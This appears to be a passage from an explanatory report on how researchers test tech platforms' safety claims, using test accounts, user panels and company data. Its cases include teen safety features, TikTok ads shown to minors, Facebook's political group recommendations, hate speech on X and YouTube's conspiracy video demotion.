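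The two sides also disagree about what Instagram's messaging restriction should do. The researchers found that, as Meta had promised, adults could not start a chat with a child who didn't follow them. But they called the protection "compromised" because an adult can reply freely once the child writes first. Meta said it intended this, since the child evidently wants to connect. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* (2026) first implied that the restriction had failed, then removed the passage because the feature was working as intended.

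When a teenager's account reached YouTube's 60-minute limit for short videos, the app showed a reminder with a link to change the limit and a button to ignore it for the day. TikTok made users wait five seconds before they could continue, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* (2026). The researchers call this "failure by design". A company that promised only a reminder has kept its word, but such a reminder probably protects very few children. In TikTok's own tests, which came to light in the Kentucky lawsuit, its 60-minute prompt reduced average use by about a minute and a half.

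### Should a hidden feature count as a failure?

Northeastern Global News divides the 51 failures into three groups. Nine features were missing, meaning the researchers could not trigger them. Another 34 were broken, and 12 of those were also buried, meaning they were too deep in the settings or too hard to configure for a typical child. The remaining eight worked but were buried. The total therefore depends on whether a working but buried feature counts as a failure.

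| Standard | Failures out of 86 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' standard | 51 | 59% |
| Features that work but are hard to find pass | 43 | 50% |
| Missing features pass as well | 34 | 40% |

The choice affects Duffy's headline claim that more than half of the protections "don't work as advertised". Without the eight that were only buried, the figure is exactly half. Two in five features failed even in the last row, which is the most favorable to the companies because it assumes that all nine missing features exist and work.

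Testers have good reason to count buried features as failures, because a setting can't protect children who never find it, and companies cite the number of safety features they offer as evidence that they care about safety. In the 2025 tests, a teenager who wanted Instagram notifications only for messages from friends had to go through 50 switches on 10 screens. Instagram could truthfully say that the option existed, but few teenagers would have the patience to set it up.

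It is hard to say how difficult a setting must be to find before it counts as "buried", and the researchers made that judgment themselves. They could have asked 50 teenagers to find each setting and counted how many succeeded within a few minutes. The companies could give a better answer, because they know how many users have turned each setting on. Meta has not disclosed even what share of parents use its parental controls, according to First Amendment Watch.

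### The advocacy groups behind the studies

Both studies had support from the Heat Initiative, which TIME describes as a group that pressures technology companies to make their platforms safer for children. Engadget names it as a publisher of the 2026 study. Several other campaign groups backed the 2025 report, including two founded by bereaved parents who blame Instagram, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS. The report includes a call for Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. Béjar told Hendrix that he brought in advocacy groups because he believes only regulation will improve matters. Edelson's research group noted in the report that it did not help write the sections on legislation and does not endorse any legislation.

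These interests can hardly affect whether a message arrives on a phone, especially when the testers record the screen and a journalist gets the same result. They are more likely to affect judgments, such as whether to rate a flawed tool red or yellow, whether a setting is hard to find, and how to word the press release. Fairplay's 17% figure, for example, reflects a judgment made against the company without good reason.

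The replications by Reuters and the Times also support individual findings much better than they support the percentages, because reporters tend to check the most alarming failures, not the borderline ratings or the features that passed. A fairer check of the percentages would be to give the recordings to raters with no stake in the result and publish how often they agree.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

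Test accounts can also show whether a platform complies with a law. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone likes. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Slovakia tested whether TikTok follows the ban.

They created pairs of accounts, one with an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender, location in Germany and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The researchers dropped a fourth pair, focused on politics, because they and their software had trouble classifying its videos.

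For one day, a program signaled each account's interest to TikTok by searching for relevant videos, watching them to the end, liking them and saving them. Then, for ten days in December 2025, the two accounts in each pair scrolled at the same time for an hour a day. They engaged with videos that matched their interest and skipped the rest.

The six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising of three kinds:

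- **Formal ads**, for which someone pays TikTok. Only these count as advertising under the Digital Services Act.
- **Disclosed ads**, in which a brand promotes itself or pays an influencer, and the creator uses TikTok's label.
- **Undisclosed ads**, which are the same kind of content without the label.

Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time.

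| Kind of ad | Shown to minors | Matched their interest | Shown to adults | Matched their interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 28 | 14% | 515 | 21% |
| Disclosed or undisclosed | 237 | 92% | 566 | 80% |

A match between ads and an account's interest doesn't prove profiling on its own, because TikTok might show everyone a lot of beauty ads. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, the share of ads on the same subject among accounts of the same age group with other interests. Gaming ads made up 41 of the 44 disclosed and undisclosed ads (93%) shown to the minor interested in gaming and none of the 193 shown to the other two minors, a difference of 93 percentage points. The difference was 86 points for beauty and 84 for fitness. For adults' formal ads, which TikTok may lawfully personalise, it was only 10 to 16 points.

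Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with the ban. Minors in their data clearly got far fewer formal ads than adults, but 28 ads are too few to establish that TikTok doesn't profile minors. The fitness account received none. Of the 7 formal ads shown to the gaming account, 3 were about gaming, compared with 2 of the 21 shown to the other minors' accounts. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so it doesn't prove profiling, but it isn't reassuring either. Profiling as mild as that found for adults would have been very hard to detect in so small a sample.

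The result for the other kinds of ad is much firmer. It rests on only three minors' accounts, all new and each with a single interest, but the difference was very large for every one. Adults' accounts had large differences too, of 60 to 87 points, so the result doesn't show that TikTok singles out minors for hidden advertising. The researchers also didn't compare these ads with the ordinary videos in the same feeds, so the recommender system may simply give a beauty fan beauty videos, many of which happen to be ads. Either way, the system uses what it has learned about a teenager to choose the ads she sees.

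Minors saw 265 ads, of which 237 (89%) fell outside the legal definition. Creators had labelled only 14 of those 237. TikTok offers a labelling tool, as the law requires, but the law does not require it to add missing labels. TikTok's help pages for businesses nevertheless claim that it flags commercial videos by signs such as promo codes and brand mentions. The researchers looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers and found some unlabelled ones with thousands of views that openly mentioned a brand partnership.

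The researchers want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose instead of by who gets paid, and to make platforms find and label undisclosed ads. They argue that TikTok should be able to do this better than their own small model, which was given only three frames of each video. But if TikTok's model also misclassified one video in ten, it would wrongly label many ordinary posts as advertising, so creators would need a quick way to appeal.

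## Studies of real users, with and without company data

Test accounts can't show how many people receive a certain kind of post. To find that out, researchers can recruit a user panel, a group of real users who agree to have parts of their feeds recorded, usually by an app or browser extension. In a related method called data donation, users ask the platform for a copy of their records and give it to researchers.

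Real users' feeds reflect years of likes and friendships, so a company can't dismiss results from studying them as the product of a newly made account. But volunteers may differ from other users, and researchers can't control what they do.

### Facebook's promise about political groups

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The company's research had suggested such recommendations steered people towards divisive and extremist groups. Facebook repeated the promise on 11 January 2021, days after rioters stormed the Capitol.

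The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the promise with a paid panel called Citizen Browser. Panelists across the United States installed a desktop application that captured data from their Facebook feeds. To protect their privacy, The Markup removed identifying details automatically and deleted the raw data after a month.

The panel had more than 1,900 members in December 2020. Of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended to them most often, 12 were political. For panelists who had voted for Donald Trump, almost a quarter of the top 100 and half of the top 10 were political.

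Facebook had not explained how it defined a political group, so the reporters judged each one by its name, description, rules and posts. Three of the 12 are debatable: the "Dr. Fauci Fan Club", "Funny Trump Memes" and a group for viewers of John Oliver's comedy show. "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024" was clearly political. Facebook recommended it to 19% of the panel's Trump voters, and its administrator had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol".

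The panel was older, whiter and better educated than the country, and it had only 508 Trump voters and 1,214 Biden voters. But Trump voters got more of the political recommendations, so a panel that matched the electorate would probably have made Facebook look worse.

Internal documents from Frances Haugen later confirmed and explained the finding. The Markup reported in October 2021 that a Facebook team began investigating on the day the article appeared. Facebook's filter classified a group by what its members had posted or viewed in the previous seven days. A group named after a presidential candidate could therefore drop off the list of political groups after one quiet week, and Facebook could recommend it again. This turnover accounted for almost 90% of the political recommendation views that Facebook counted. The recommendation systems also took up to two days to pick up changes to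 the list.

Within a week, an employee declared the problem "mitigated", and at first such recommendations almost vanished. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) then covered the four months from February to June. Only one of the top 100 groups was now political, but just under a third of the 2,315 panelists had received at least one political recommendation. This was probably an undercount, because the reporters searched group names only for the two main parties and a list of national politicians.

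Facebook replied that over 75% of these groups had each been recommended to only one panelist, and that together they made up 0.2% of all the groups recommended to the panel. Both sides' figures can be right. If everyone gets 200 recommendations and 0.2% of them are political, about a third of people will get at least one. A filter that keeps political groups to 0.2% of recommendations is working fairly well, but Zuckerberg had promised to stop recommending them altogether.

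A panel like this also depends on the platform's design. Facebook later changed its code, which temporarily hampered the data collection, according to Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*.

### Whether "not interested" changes anything

The Markup could only observe what Facebook did. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, went further and ran a randomised experiment on YouTube without YouTube's help. It wanted to test YouTube's claim, made on its help pages, that user controls gave viewers "several ways to influence these recommendations" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

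For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data through a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and recommendations. Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did for each volunteer, according to its *Quantitative study*. In four groups, it sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals ("dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history"), while in the control group it sent nothing.

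Research assistants then examined about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a video that someone had rejected with one that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They counted the recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "not interested" only 11%, according to Engadget.

The Independent quoted YouTube's response that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure. Someone who rejects one list of scary film scenes may still want to see others, but Mozilla counted recommending a similar list from the same channel as a failure.

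The objection is weaker for "don't recommend channel", which sounds like a plain instruction. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.1% among people whose button sent the instruction. That is a large reduction, but a viewer would expect zero. Mozilla could not rule out that some of these people had gone back to the channel on their own, though it doubted that this explained every case.

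Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, studied the same controls with 139 test accounts and got very different results. They had each account play 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic by a single method.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla's volunteers) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues' test accounts) |
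|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The test accounts repeatedly pressed "not interested" on videos about the topic and watched nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and later watch a similar one, which would suggest to YouTube that they liked the subject after all. Mozilla also counted the recommendations beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any of the controls. So the button can probably clear a topic from a determined user's homepage while doing little for a typical user.

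The 88% figure is less precise than it looks because it is based on five accounts per topic, with ten recommendations each. For the political left, the fall from 28% to 10% was a drop from 14 videos to 5.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44% did not know the "not interested" button existed. In Mozilla's experiment, volunteers with the extension's more visible button gave feedback about twice as often as those without it.

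TikTok makes a similar promise about its "Not interested" option, which users reach through the share menu or by pressing and holding a video. To test this, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, recorded the data that one test account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, which gave several accounts the same viewing history. Any difference that then appeared between the feeds had to come from the accounts' later activity or from chance.

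In a test with accounts that had watched cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". The last figure is about the same as for an account with no known interests, so the "Not interested" option works while people use it.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again, and in many cases the feed went back to showing a lot of it. After 200 videos of skipping, cooking came back in all five runs, fitness in four and sports betting in two. Topics returned less often after accounts had used the "Not interested" button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but the accounts had resumed watching the topic, so the result doesn't show that the button's effect wears off by itself. Most viewers want a feed to respond to renewed interest,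 but for someone trying to give up betting, one evening of watching betting videos could bring them back.

### Hate speech on X, counted in posts and in views

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Five weeks later he wrote that views of hate speech "continue to decline". According to *Elon Musk's Twitter is at a crossroads* (Robison, 2023), the company said in July 2023 that 99.99% of views went to healthy content. The company also shared an estimate by Sprinklr, a software firm, that views of hate speech were 30% lower than before the purchase.

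The definition of hate speech greatly affects estimates of how common it is. PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower* (2023) reports that Sprinklr put hate speech at 0.003%, while Twitter estimated 0.012%. A company that switched from Twitter's method to Sprinklr's could announce a 75% fall without any change in what people saw. According to The Hindu, in an earlier analysis for Twitter, Sprinklr started from a list of 300 English slurs, used a narrower definition of hate than Twitter did and reported nothing on hateful images.

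Outside researchers found the opposite trend, but they counted posts. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) reported a dramatic rise in hate speech in the weeks around the purchase. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, extended the period to January 2022 through June 2023 to see whether the rise lasted. They collected posts containing listed slurs from random five-minute intervals each day, then used Google's Perspective software to discard any it did not rate as clearly toxic. In a manual check of 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were harmful.

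| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| All posts in a comparison sample | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

The method catches only a small part of the hate on the platform, so the trend matters more than the totals. In April 2023, a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a surge of abuse, but the increase in hate was still 44% with the worst week excluded.

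Hateful posts could increase in number but get fewer views in total if X shows each one to fewer people, as it says it does under its policy of limiting their reach. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes as a substitute. In the 2023 data, posts with more likes tended to have more views, though the link was far from perfect (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match).

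The rise in likes makes X's claim less plausible but doesn't disprove it. If views fell by 30% while likes rose by 70%, the posts must have received about 2.4 times as many likes per view as before. That could happen if X hid hateful posts from most people and left them visible mainly to followers who agreed with them. X could settle the matter by publishing view counts for both periods and the definition it used.

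The comparison with ordinary posts is also unreliable. The paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%. Likes on hateful posts rose by more than any of these figures, but the size of the gap is unclear.

The researchers also can't say that Musk's policies caused the increase, and they don't claim to. Hate speech began to rise shortly before he took over, perhaps because users expected looser rules. They also had no comparable platform without a new owner to use as a control.

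Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that shared the same posts, used identical strings of hashtags or were active at the same times. They found no significant drop in these coordinated accounts' activity after the purchase. This comparison appears to cover only accounts that posted both before and after the purchase. If so, it would miss any bots that X had removed. A separate check of 100 random accounts from each period found higher bot scores after the purchase, which is evidence against a large clean-up, but the samples were small.

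Nobody outside X can easily repeat the work. The company cut off the researchers' access while they were still collecting data. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that academic access ended around September 2023 and that such a study is now basically impossible (*Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X*, 2025).

### An error in Facebook's data for academics

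Companies can fill these gaps by giving researchers internal data, but the researchers then have to trust what they receive. Facebook had given academics a large dataset on how people interacted with links on the platform. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the data did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Facebook admitted that it had left out the many American users whose political leanings it could not infer, and apologised for what it called a technical error.

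The missing people were mostly those who took little interest in politics, which could distort results badly. Suppose politically active users click on 10 misleading links a year and everyone else clicks on 2. If the groups are the same size, the true average is 6, but a researcher with Facebook's dataset would have found 10. There is no sign that Facebook left these people out on purpose, and the error might well have made the platform look worse. Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures to compare.

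### The 2020 election experiments

Facebook and Instagram cooperated much more closely with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen, consenting users from the normal feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Only a company can easily do this on such a scale inside its own app.

People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a noticeably different mix of political content. But the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Meta presented the findings as further evidence that its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

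In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the experiment overlapped with temporary emergency changes Facebook had made to its feed around the election to limit misinformation. Users in the control group therefore had a normal feed with less misinformation than usual.

Suppose, for example, that 4% of posts in both the usual feed and the chronological one normally come from untrustworthy sources. If emergency measures temporarily cut the share in the usual feed to 3%, an experiment run during that time will make the algorithm seem to protect people from such sources, although it otherwise makes no difference.

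Guess and colleagues stood by their results, replying that they had measured the effect of the feed as it was at the time and had already cautioned that a different period or algorithm might give a different answer. Random assignment makes the comparison valid for those months, but the emergency changes limit what anyone, including Meta, can conclude about Facebook's feed in an ordinary year.

Gauthier and colleagues found another reason for caution in an experiment they ran on X without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

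Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect, as in Meta's experiment.

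The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and that they keep following them after it is switched off. If so, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, would miss the influence it has already had. The difference may also be due to who took part. Only 24% had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who choose it may react differently from others.

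Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the Meta project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the academics' position "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what it contained, so the academics could request only analyses they knew were possible. Wagner concluded that the project should not be a model for future cooperation between companies and researchers.

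### Who decides what outsiders can see

Meta also controlled CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most engagement. Journalists used it to track false stories as they spread, often to the company's embarrassment. Meta shut it down in August 2024 and now offers the Meta Content Library instead. The new tool has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, including view counts, but researchers must apply for access and belong to an academic or non-profit institution. That excludes most newsrooms, which had produced much of the critical reporting.

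The EU's Digital Services Act makes access a legal right in some cases. Very large platforms must let qualified researchers use data that is already public, and the European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing this. Since the end of October 2025, researchers can also request internal data, in these steps:

1. The researchers apply to a national regulator. They have to show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study risks to people in the EU.
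2. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request.
3. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides.

The rules give the results of tests on new features as an example of what researchers may request, so researchers could ask for a comparison with a holdout group. But they need to know roughly what a company has measured before they can ask for it, which was also Wagner's concern about the Meta project.

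Even a public database can mislead if the company knows how outsiders search it. Meta's ad library lets anyone look up the ads running on its platforms. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about Meta's effort to make scam ads harder for regulators and journalists to find there. According to the documents, staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names regulators were likely to search for, ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads that came up.

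Meta answered that removing a scam ad from the library also removes it from the platform, so users were better protected. That is true of each deleted ad, but a regulator can still overestimate the overall improvement. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual searches find 500. If Meta deletes 450 of those, the regulator sees a 90% drop, while the total on the platform has fallen by only 4.5%. Regulators can guard against this by changing their search terms without notice, or by requiring the company to give them a random sample of all its ads.

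## YouTube's 2019 claim about conspiracy videos, tested in several ways

In 2019 YouTube said it had sharply cut the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that its system had recommended. Researchers have tested this claim with several of the methods described so far, including test accounts and a user panel, so it is a good case for comparing those methods.

### What YouTube announced

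On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting phony miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat, or making blatantly false claims about events like the 9/11 attacks. The change would apply to less than 1% of the content on YouTube, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos would stay on YouTube, where people could still find them through search and a channel's subscribers might still see them recommended.

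In June, YouTube reported the first result in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), which said the "number of views" that such content got from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. Nieman Lab (2019) quoted the same words at the time. But the copy now on YouTube's blog gives the 50% as a fall in watch time, and no note explains the change. The two measures can differ a good deal. If people watch half as many of these videos but spend 50% longer on each, views fall by 50% but watch time falls by only 25%.

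The best-known figure comes from YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published on 3 December 2019. It reported a 70% average drop in US watch time of this content "coming from non-subscribed recommendations", which presumably means recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. According to a footnote, YouTube compared the 28 days up to 14 October with the time in January when it first took action.

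YouTube's spokespeople later made the claim sound broader. According to Mozilla's timeline of the company's replies to critics, one spokesman in March 2020 didn't mention that the claim covered only recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. Another spoke in February 2021 of a 70% fall in views.

### What YouTube left out

According to the South China Morning Post's *What's happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, YouTube did not say how much time people still spent on such videos or whether they clicked on them less often, and it gave no worldwide figures. YouTube also gave no baseline for the 70% figure, just as it gave none for its "2X more" claim about predatory comments. It wrote only that borderline content made up "a fraction of 1%" of what Americans watched.

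Mozilla objected that same week to the "glaring absence of publicly verifiable data" and asked how many hours of borderline content YouTube was still suggesting. YouTube later set a more useful target of keeping views of borderline content from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of all views, someone who watches 20 videos a day could still see one such video every ten days on average.

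YouTube also did not publish a list of the videos it counted or a precise definition of what qualified. It did explain how it finds such videos. Outside evaluators rate a sample, with up to nine opinions on each video, and the company uses their ratings to train models that look for similar content. YouTube did not say whether it used the same models to calculate the 70%. If it did, the count left out any videos the models missed.

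### Did YouTube recommend fewer conspiracy videos?

For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid began collecting data in October 2018, three months before the announcement. Every day until February 2020, their program took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They analysed the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, a total of more than 8 million recommendations.

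The researchers trained a classifier to estimate how likely each video was to be conspiratorial, based on its title, description, tags, transcript and comments. They tested it on 340 videos they had labelled by hand. Of the videos it flagged, 78% were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

By this estimate, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% in early June 2019. The researchers also calculated the share with more weight given to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see those recommendations. This weighted share peaked at about 6%, fell to its lowest point in May 2019 and then rose again. By February 2020 it was 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

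Conspiracy recommendations were unusually common just before January 2019, so some of the later fall that YouTube reported might have happened anyway. YouTube mentioned no holdout group that would have shown how much.

Other results are much harder to explain without a deliberate change. Ten channels accounted for more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar finding from the Queensland University of Technology about the "Alternative Influence Network", a researcher's name for a group of politically extreme channels. Those channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. The news rarely changes that fast, so YouTube almost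 certainly demoted many of these channels.

YouTube reduced recommendations of some conspiracy theories more than others. Faddoul and his co-authors found few recommendations of videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named, and found no recommendations of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus. But YouTube still recommended videos about alien contact, end-of-the-world prophecies and QAnon, a theory built on anonymous posts by someone who claimed access to US government secrets. Engadget's *YouTube's tweaks to recommend fewer conspiracy videos seem to be working* adds that recommendations of videos denying climate change hardly fell.

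Five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25% of conspiratorial recommendations. Some of that increase may come from the classifier's mistakes. Buntain and his co-authors found 28 of the flagged videos on mainstream news channels, most of them about UFOs. One was titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens".

The study's main limitation is that the program was never logged in, so YouTube had no viewing history with which to personalise its recommendations. In October 2019 YouTube had criticised an earlier tool by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer and one of the study's three researchers. The company pointed out that most recommendations are personalised and that the tool counted a suggestion far down the list as much as the first one. Both points are fair and also apply to this study. The researchers also left out the homepage,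 which YouTube describes as one of the two main places where its recommendations appear.

### Did the videos spread less on other sites?

People also find YouTube videos through links on other platforms, which YouTube's change didn't cover. Buntain and his co-authors collected links to YouTube from about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts, from October 2018 to May 2019. They then modelled the daily number of links to each kind of video to see whether it suddenly jumped or dropped after the announcement, or whether its trend changed.

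| Videos | Sharing on Twitter | Sharing on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,752 videos that Faddoul's classifier had flagged | Downward trend | Downward trend |
| 40,764 videos from the Alternative Influence Network | Downward trend | Downward trend |
| About 85,800 videos from 80 conspiracy-oriented channels | No significant change | Jump of about 16% |
| About 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels | Upward trend | Jump and upward trend |

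For the flagged videos, the model estimated a fall of about 0.7% a day. This estimate may be exaggerated in YouTube's favor, because the list included only videos that YouTube had recommended often. A conspiracy video uploaded in May 2019 that YouTube didn't recommend would be missing from the list, however many people shared it. The list therefore probably contains too few videos from the later months.

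Sharing of videos from the Alternative Influence Network also fell, by about 0.3% a day. This result is more convincing because the researchers included every video they could find from the network's channels.

Buntain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the rise in sharing from conspiracy-oriented channels. The channels may have switched to milder videos that YouTube would still recommend, or YouTube may have replaced the videos it stopped recommending with others from the same channels. A third possibility is that the channels studied were the ones that were growing, because the researchers could only include channels that still existed when they compiled the list.

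They also measured sharing, not viewing. A video that fewer people link to can still gain viewers, and YouTube does not publish the data needed to check whether this happened.

### What do people who watch conspiracy videos get next?

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) used test accounts to study how YouTube treats someone who regularly watches conspiracy videos, which logged-out recommendations can't show. In March 2021, each account watched 40 videos that promoted one conspiracy theory and then 40 that debunked it. The five topics were 9/11, the moon landing, flat earth, vaccines and "chemtrails" (the idea that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals). The researchers ran the test ten times for each topic.

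They gave a recommended video a score of 1 if it promoted a conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked one, and 0 if it did neither. They took their topics and many of their videos from a similar study by Hussein and colleagues in mid-2019, so they could compare the two studies' average scores.

| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
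| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Yes, better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Yes, worse |
| All five | −0.07 | −0.04 | No |

The researchers expected an improvement after YouTube's promises but found none overall. For vaccines, the share of recommended videos that promoted the conspiracy theory rose from 1% to 8%. The researchers suspect that the pandemic changed what people were uploading, so the results could have worsened even if YouTube's algorithm had stayed the same or improved.

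The study doesn't refute the 70% claim, because its baseline dates from mid-2019, when YouTube had already made its first changes and reported a 50% fall. The comparison could only detect later progress. If the 50% and the 70% refer to the same measure, watch time then fell from 50% to 30% of its original level, a further cut of 40%. The study's accounts showed no sign of such a cut, but they behaved like devoted conspiracy viewers, who are a small part of YouTube's audience.

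The second half of the experiment was more encouraging, because it showed that watching debunking videos could reverse the rise in conspiracy recommendations. On the 9/11 topic, the share of recommendations that promoted conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43% while the accounts watched conspiracy videos, then fell to 13% after they watched debunking videos.

### Is it the algorithm or the viewer?

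Real people may never behave like these accounts. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension. From July to December 2020, it recorded what they watched on YouTube and what YouTube recommended beside it. The researchers searched this data for 290 "extremist" channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They drew the channels from lists by academics, journalists and campaign groups.

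Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6%, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones.

Most of the audience had chosen these channels. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. About half of all views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube. The heaviest viewers also tended to have shown strong resentment of women in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicted that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, compared with 383 minutes for someone with the highest score.

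Chen and her co-authors then counted "rabbit hole" events, in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. These events happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of all video visits. Both figures support the view that YouTube rarely pushed new people towards such channels in 2020. But 3% of 100 million users would be 3 million people. The extension also didn't record viewing on phones.

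The panel also has no data from before 2019, so it can't show whether YouTube's changes that year had an effect. The researchers note that YouTube may have led some of these people to extreme channels years earlier. By 2020 they would already have been subscribers, so their viewing would look like their own choice.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two influences by experiment. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched some far-right content, and set up four test accounts for each person. All four watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three chose 60 from YouTube's recommendations by a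 fixed rule, such as always taking the top sidebar suggestion.

On average, the three accounts that followed the recommender system's suggestions ended up with videos that were less partisan than the real person's, the opposite of what we would expect if the system pushed people towards extremes. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right recommendations disappeared from their sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few were still on the homepage after 90.

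This design isolates the effect of the recommendations better than the others, but the real people had also found some of their videos through YouTube's suggestions. Someone who always clicks on the most extreme of 20 suggestions will look more partisan than an account that picks one at random, even though YouTube offered the extreme video. The researchers also measured political leaning rather than conspiracy theories, although they got similar results when they scored channels by how anti-establishment they were. They ran the experiment in early 2023 and couldn't test whether the 2019 changes explain the result, because that would require the older system, which they note nobody can recreate.

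### How a 40% fall and a 70% fall can both be right

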